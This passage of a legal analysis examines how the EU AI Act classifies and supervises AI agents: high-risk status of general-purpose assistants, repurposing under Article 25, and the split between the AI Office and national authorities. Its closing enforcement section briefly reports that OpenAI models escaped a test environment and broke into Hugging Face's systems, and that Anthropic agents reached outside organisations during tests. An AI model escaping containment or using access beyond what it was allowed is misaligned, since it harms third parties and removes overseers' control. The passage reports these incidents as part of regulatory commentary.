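These Commission guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Even a final version would not bind courts.

Hacker and Holweg hold that a general-purpose system is high-risk from the start only if its provider aimed it specifically at a high-risk use. In their view, excluding such uses in the instructions is only an extra precaution. Their main argument is that Article 25(1)(c) refers to general-purpose systems that are not yet high-risk and become so when someone changes their purpose. That rule would be pointless if every general-purpose system were already high-risk.

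This argument does not refute the Commission's draft. Under the draft, a general-purpose system is not high-risk if its provider has credibly excluded high-risk uses, and Article 25(1)(c) still applies when a customer ignores the exclusion.

There are better arguments against the draft. The definition of intended purpose refers to a "specific" context, and a promise to help with everything doesn't specify one. The draft also treats reasonably foreseeable uses as evidence of what a provider intends, although two paragraphs earlier it distinguishes the intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The negotiating history is also evidence against the draft, since the final Act left out the high-risk duties that the November 2023 compromise had proposed for general-purpose systems.

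On the other hand, if silence were enough to avoid the high-risk rules, a provider could sell an agent for "any office task", know that many customers use it for recruitment, and leave the duties to them. Hacker and Holweg's reading seems to fit the text somewhat better. But a provider that relies on it takes a considerable risk, because the Commission and national authorities may well follow the draft once it is final.

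### An office agent that screens job applicants

An accountancy firm tells the Lisbon start-up's assistant to read 200 applications in its jobs mailbox and list the ten best candidates. Filtering applications and evaluating candidates are Annex III uses. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, mentions that Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk. The exception probably does not apply here, because it excludes systems that profile people. The assistant is therefore high-risk in this use, but who counts as its provider can depend on which of the two readings is used.

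| What the start-up's materials say | European Commission's draft | Hacker and Holweg |
|---|---|---|
| They promote the assistant for screening applicants | The start-up is the provider of a high-risk system | The same |
| They offer help with "any office task" and exclude nothing | The start-up is the provider of a high-risk system, and the firm is a deployer | The assistant is not high-risk when sold, and the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
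| They clearly and consistently exclude high-risk uses | The assistant is not high-risk when sold, and the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system | The same |

In the middle case, the draft would make the start-up's product high-risk for every customer, including those who use it only to arrange meetings, because the classification depends on how the start-up presents the product.

DLA Piper (2026) sets out a third argument, that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose by choosing a specific use. This often leads to the same result as Hacker and Holweg's reading, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. The user's choice matters because Article 25(1)(c) gives it legal effect, but only if the system was not already high-risk.

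It is also unclear how much use counts as changing a system's purpose. An employee who once asks the assistant to compare two CVs uses it less for hiring than a firm that sends every application through it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

If the accountancy firm became the provider, it would need a risk management system, suitable data governance, logs, instructions, human oversight and a conformity assessment. It could hardly meet these duties alone, because it did not build the assistant and knows little about the model's training data. If it were only a deployer, its duties would include monitoring the system and telling applicants about its use.

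Under Article 25(2), as adopted in 2024, the original provider must cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. Hacker and Holweg point out that negotiators removed model providers from this duty, so the Californian developer does not owe the firm this help. They therefore consider compliance "almost impossible" for a new provider. That may be a little too pessimistic, because Article 53(1)(b) separately requires model providers to give information to companies that build the model into their systems, and Article 25(4) requires suppliers and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the help the provider needs. But it is doubtful whether a firm that has only repurposed a finished assistant can invoke Article 53(1)(b).

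The duty to help under Article 25(2) does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the start-up excludes high-risk uses in this way, it keeps its assistant out of the high-risk category and does not have to help a customer that ignores the exclusion. The accountancy firm would then be the provider of a high-risk system, with no right to assistance under Article 25(2). A customer should therefore check the provider's exclusions before using a general agent in recruitment.

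The start-up would have difficulties of its own as the provider of a high-risk agent. Hacker and Holweg worry that logging every step would take enormous amounts of storage and energy, although Article 12 requires logs of relevant events, which may not include every intermediate step. A harder problem is that an agent's behaviour can change in use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy" the Act's essential requirements. Such drift also makes it hard to tell when an agent has changed enough to need a new assessment.

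The high-risk rules do not apply until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the others still in development. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption will probably not last long for an agent whose provider regularly replaces the model or adds tools.

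### Agents in regulated products, and agents in no category

Repurposing is harder to classify when product law is involved. Suppose a doctor uses the office assistant to suggest diagnoses. Hacker and Holweg explain that, under the case law, software is generally a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The Lisbon start-up has no such intention, so its assistant is not a medical device and needs no third-party assessment under medical device law. On a literal reading, the assistant therefore does not meet the conditions of Article 6(1).

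Hacker and Holweg argue that Article 25(1)(c) must override this result, because the provision would otherwise have no real effect for regulated products. On their reading, the doctor would become the provider of a high-risk AI system that is still not a medical device. Their concern about a gap in protection is reasonable, but they treat the manufacturer's medical purpose as unnecessary even though the assessment requirement in Article 6(1) depends on it. The recruitment case does not have this problem, since Annex III does not rely on other product laws.

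Some agents could cause widespread harm even though the Act doesn't classify any of their uses as high-risk. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. They find that it fits no category in Annex I or Annex III, so the company that assembled it would have no high-risk duties, even if a faulty update disabled a large number of computers.

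They consider a new regime for such "GPAI agents", with duties modelled on those for general-purpose models. The main counterargument they give is that most of the risk comes from the model, which the Act already regulates. The European Commission counts a model's autonomy and tool use among the factors that can lead it to designate a model as having systemic risk, and the developers of such models must consider agentic use when managing risks. But the agent's builder decides which laptops the agent can reach and whether a person checks each update first, and in this example the Act does not require the builder to assess the risks of those decisions.

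## Who supervises the agent, the AI Office or national authorities?

Who supervises an agent's provider depends mainly on who developed the model inside the agent. If one company or corporate group developed both the model and the agent, the AI Office normally supervises the provider. If the agent runs on another company's model, as the Lisbon start-up's assistant does, national market surveillance authorities normally supervise the provider. Whether the agent is a general-purpose AI system does not change this division, but it affects when national authorities must involve the AI Office.

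### Article 75 before and after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but under Article 75 the AI Office supervises some systems built on general-purpose models.

As adopted in 2024, Article 75(1) covered AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise compliance" (an online copy, the EU AI Act's *Article 75*, still has this old wording). It did not make clear whether national authorities kept their own powers over the same systems, or how it applied to groups in which one subsidiary trains the model and another sells the agent.

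The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the paragraph. The AI Office is now "exclusively competent" for two kinds of AI system:

- systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same provider, or providers in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system (an undertaking is an economic unit that can consist of several companies);
- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine, which is one that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act because of its size. Here it does not matter who made the model.

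National authorities still supervise four kinds of system that would otherwise fall under the same-developer rule. These are systems related to products under the Annex I product laws, such as medical devices; critical infrastructure systems under point 2 of Annex III; systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, as far as Article 74(6) covers them; and systems for the administration of justice. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives existing sectoral supervision as the main reason. Under the amended text, these exceptions do not apply to platforms and search engines.

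The AI Office's exclusive competence covers providers, and covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking. If the accountancy firm bought an agent directly from the Californian model developer, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the firm.

Under new Articles 75a to 75d, the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, and can demand information, enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain its system. It can make a company's commitments binding, impose fines, and impose daily penalties on a company that, for example, refuses an inspection.

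### Why the agent's generality does not decide the matter

Article 75(1) refers to AI systems "based on general-purpose AI models" and does not use the term "general-purpose AI system", which Article 3(66) defines. If the Californian developer sold an agent that could only book restaurant tables, the AI Office would supervise it even though it could not serve a variety of purposes. The Lisbon start-up's assistant can serve many purposes, but national authorities supervise it because the start-up did not develop the model.

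The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states, confirms that "there are general-purpose AI systems that do not fall under Article 75(1)". The presentation concerned the proposed amendment, but the final text kept the same-developer condition.

A start-up's agent can still come under the AI Office if the start-up fine-tunes a model so heavily that it becomes the provider of the modified version, because it would then have developed both the model and the agent. The result is less clear if the start-up becomes a model's provider only because the original developer excluded the EU market. The AI Office would then supervise the start-up as a model provider, but on a literal reading national authorities would still supervise its agent, because the start-up did not develop the model.

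If a very large online marketplace built the Lisbon assistant into its website under the start-up's brand, the AI Office would supervise the start-up as the provider of a system integrated into the platform. If the marketplace were only a deployer, a national authority would still supervise its compliance with the AI Act, even though the Commission already supervises it under the Digital Services Act.

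### How the AI Office can still become involved

Article 75(2) uses the term "general-purpose AI systems", and covers those that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaches the Act, it must cooperate with the AI Office in evaluating the system, and inform the other national authorities and the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

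The test is what deployers can do with the system, so the Lisbon assistant would probably meet it even if the start-up's terms excluded recruitment. This is one of the few places where classification under Article 3(66) has an effect of its own, but the national authority remains responsible for the case.

Under Article 75(3), an authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for help, provided it has made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. The AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This applies only to high-risk systems, so a Portuguese authority investigating why the assistant failed to tell people that it was an AI could use the procedure only if the assistant was also high-risk.

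Article 75(2) and (3) are unlikely to have much effect before December 2027. The European Commission told member states that no AI system counts as high-risk until the classification rules in Article 6 apply. It was discussing other parts of the Act, but the same reasoning seems to hold here.

Article 75(2a), which the Digital Omnibus added, covers systems that the AI Office supervises. If the Portuguese authority suspected that the Californian developer's own agent breached the Act, it could send the AI Office a reasoned request to assess the matter. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, but it may decline to act if it gives reasons.

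Such a request has to go through the member state's single point of contact. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of theirs, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The article also describes an online tool that lets any person or company complain about systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence.

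### Two identical coding agents

If the Californian developer and a start-up in Tallinn sell coding agents with the same model, tools and code, both have the same duties as system providers, but different authorities supervise them.

| | Agent sold by the model's developer | Agent sold by the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of the provider | AI Office | National authorities |
| Supervisor of an ordinary business customer | National authority | National authority |
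| Access to information about the model | The AI Office also supervises the model | The authority can get help under Article 75(3) only if the agent is high-risk |
| Serious incident reports, if the agent is high-risk | To the AI Office | To a national authority |
| Regulatory sandbox for supervised testing | An EU sandbox, if the AI Office sets one up | A national sandbox |

Fines could also differ depending on the supervisor. Article 99(4) sets the same maximum fine for breaching Article 50 and the other provisions it lists. Under Article 75c, the AI Office can apply that maximum to a breach of any applicable provision, listed or not. For the start-up, national law determines the penalty for an unlisted breach.

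These differences don't depend on how dangerous the agents are. If the developer bought the Tallinn start-up, the AI Office would take over supervision of the start-up's agent even though its code hadn't changed. The split makes some administrative sense, because the AI Office already examines the developer's model and can examine the developer's agent at the same time. But the start-up's current supervisor needs the same information about the model and has a much weaker right to it.

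### What happened when SpaceX bought Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February. It renamed the product Grok Build in early December (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*).

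Grok Build still offers its competitors' models. According to Constantin, it includes all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models under an agreement announced on 2 December. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that Grok Build's terminal tool also supports models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several open-weight models.

The product also had in-house models before the purchase closed. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, shows that in July the company listed Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 as first-party models and described Grok 4.5 as a joint model of Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business.

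Before the purchase, national authorities would normally have supervised Cursor's agent when it ran on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The position was less clear for Grok 4.5, which two separate companies developed together. Both companies now belong to SpaceX, so an agent that runs only on Grok clearly falls under the AI Office. Under the 2024 wording, SpaceX might have argued that the subsidiaries behind the model and the editor were different providers, but the newer phrase "same undertaking" rules out that argument.

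The Act does not address what happens when a user selects a rival's model from the menu. One possibility is to treat each combination of agent and model as a separate system. The AI Office would then supervise Grok Build when it ran on Grok, and national authorities would take over when the user switched to Claude. This follows the wording of Article 75(1) closely but would be awkward in practice, because an agent that planned with one model and checked its work with another could change supervisors several times during a single task.

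It seems better to treat Grok Build as one system, since SpaceX supplies it as one product under one name. At least one of its models comes from the same undertaking as the product, so the AI Office would supervise the whole product. The AI Office also supervises the providers of the rival models, which makes it better placed than a national authority to investigate a fault that appears with only one of those models.

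This reading would let a company choose its supervisor by adding a rarely used model of its own to the menu. Regulators could limit this by asking whether the in-house model has a real role in the product, but the Act sets no threshold for that role.

Who supervises an agent also depends on which models the company offers in Europe. Grok 4.5 was not yet available in the EU when it came out in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If a European version of an agent offered only other companies' models, national authorities would have the stronger claim to supervise it.

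### Arguments about central supervision

The main argument for the AI Office is that one authority can examine the model and the agent together. The European Commission also expected savings. In December 2025 it estimated that the AI Office would need 53 extra full-time posts for its new tasks, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff, while member states would need 117 posts in total to do the same work. The Commission made these estimates in support of its own proposal, and they predate the final text, but 27 countries would plausibly duplicate some of the work.

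Member states asked whether the AI Office would be independent enough. The Commission replied that the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority but is not one, so the same independence requirements do not apply. The Commission added that it also enforces competition law. This answers the legal question, but the political one remains because the Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where many of the companies concerned are based. The reply is also hard to reconcile with *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the AI Office "the same role and responsibility as a market surveillance authority".

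Staffing is a more immediate problem. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and that not all of them worked on enforcement. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the Commission's powers over models began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

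Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues put base salaries for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office is to receive "adequate resources", but the amount will be set through the ordinary budget procedure.

National authorities are hardly better prepared. Denmark had not designated its supervisor by early August 2026, according to the Danish news report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026). A German draft law from September 2025 proposed 100 posts for the national body, but smaller countries may struggle to hire even a few people who can test an agent.

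Gardhouse and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that agents strain the division of authority itself. Suppose the Lisbon assistant deletes a client's files after misreading a message from a calendar tool. The cause could be the model, which the AI Office supervises, or the scaffolding, which a national authority supervises. It could also be the calendar tool, whose supplier may be neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act. The AI Office and the national authority would each have only part of the evidence.

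They suggest pooling the information that authorities already collect under the Act in the AI Office or another central body. For agents built on third-party models, this seems more useful than having the AI Office supervise a few more products, because the national authority could see the evidence about the model while keeping the case. The 30-day procedure in Article 75(3) provides some of this access, but only on request and only for high-risk systems.

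### Enforcement up to December 2026

Publicly known enforcement has so far concerned models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The most prominent matter involves agents being tested rather than agent products. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents also reached outside organisations during tests that summer. By mid-October the AI Office was looking into both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents.

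In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had happened and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office could open its first formal proceedings that month or in January (cited in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Those cases would be based on the rules for general-purpose models, because the agents were running in the developers' own tests.

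Neither the AI Office nor any national authority appears to have announced a case under the Act against an agent product by early December 2026. This is unsurprising because the duty to disclose that a system is AI had applied for only four months, and the high-risk rules were not due to apply for another year.
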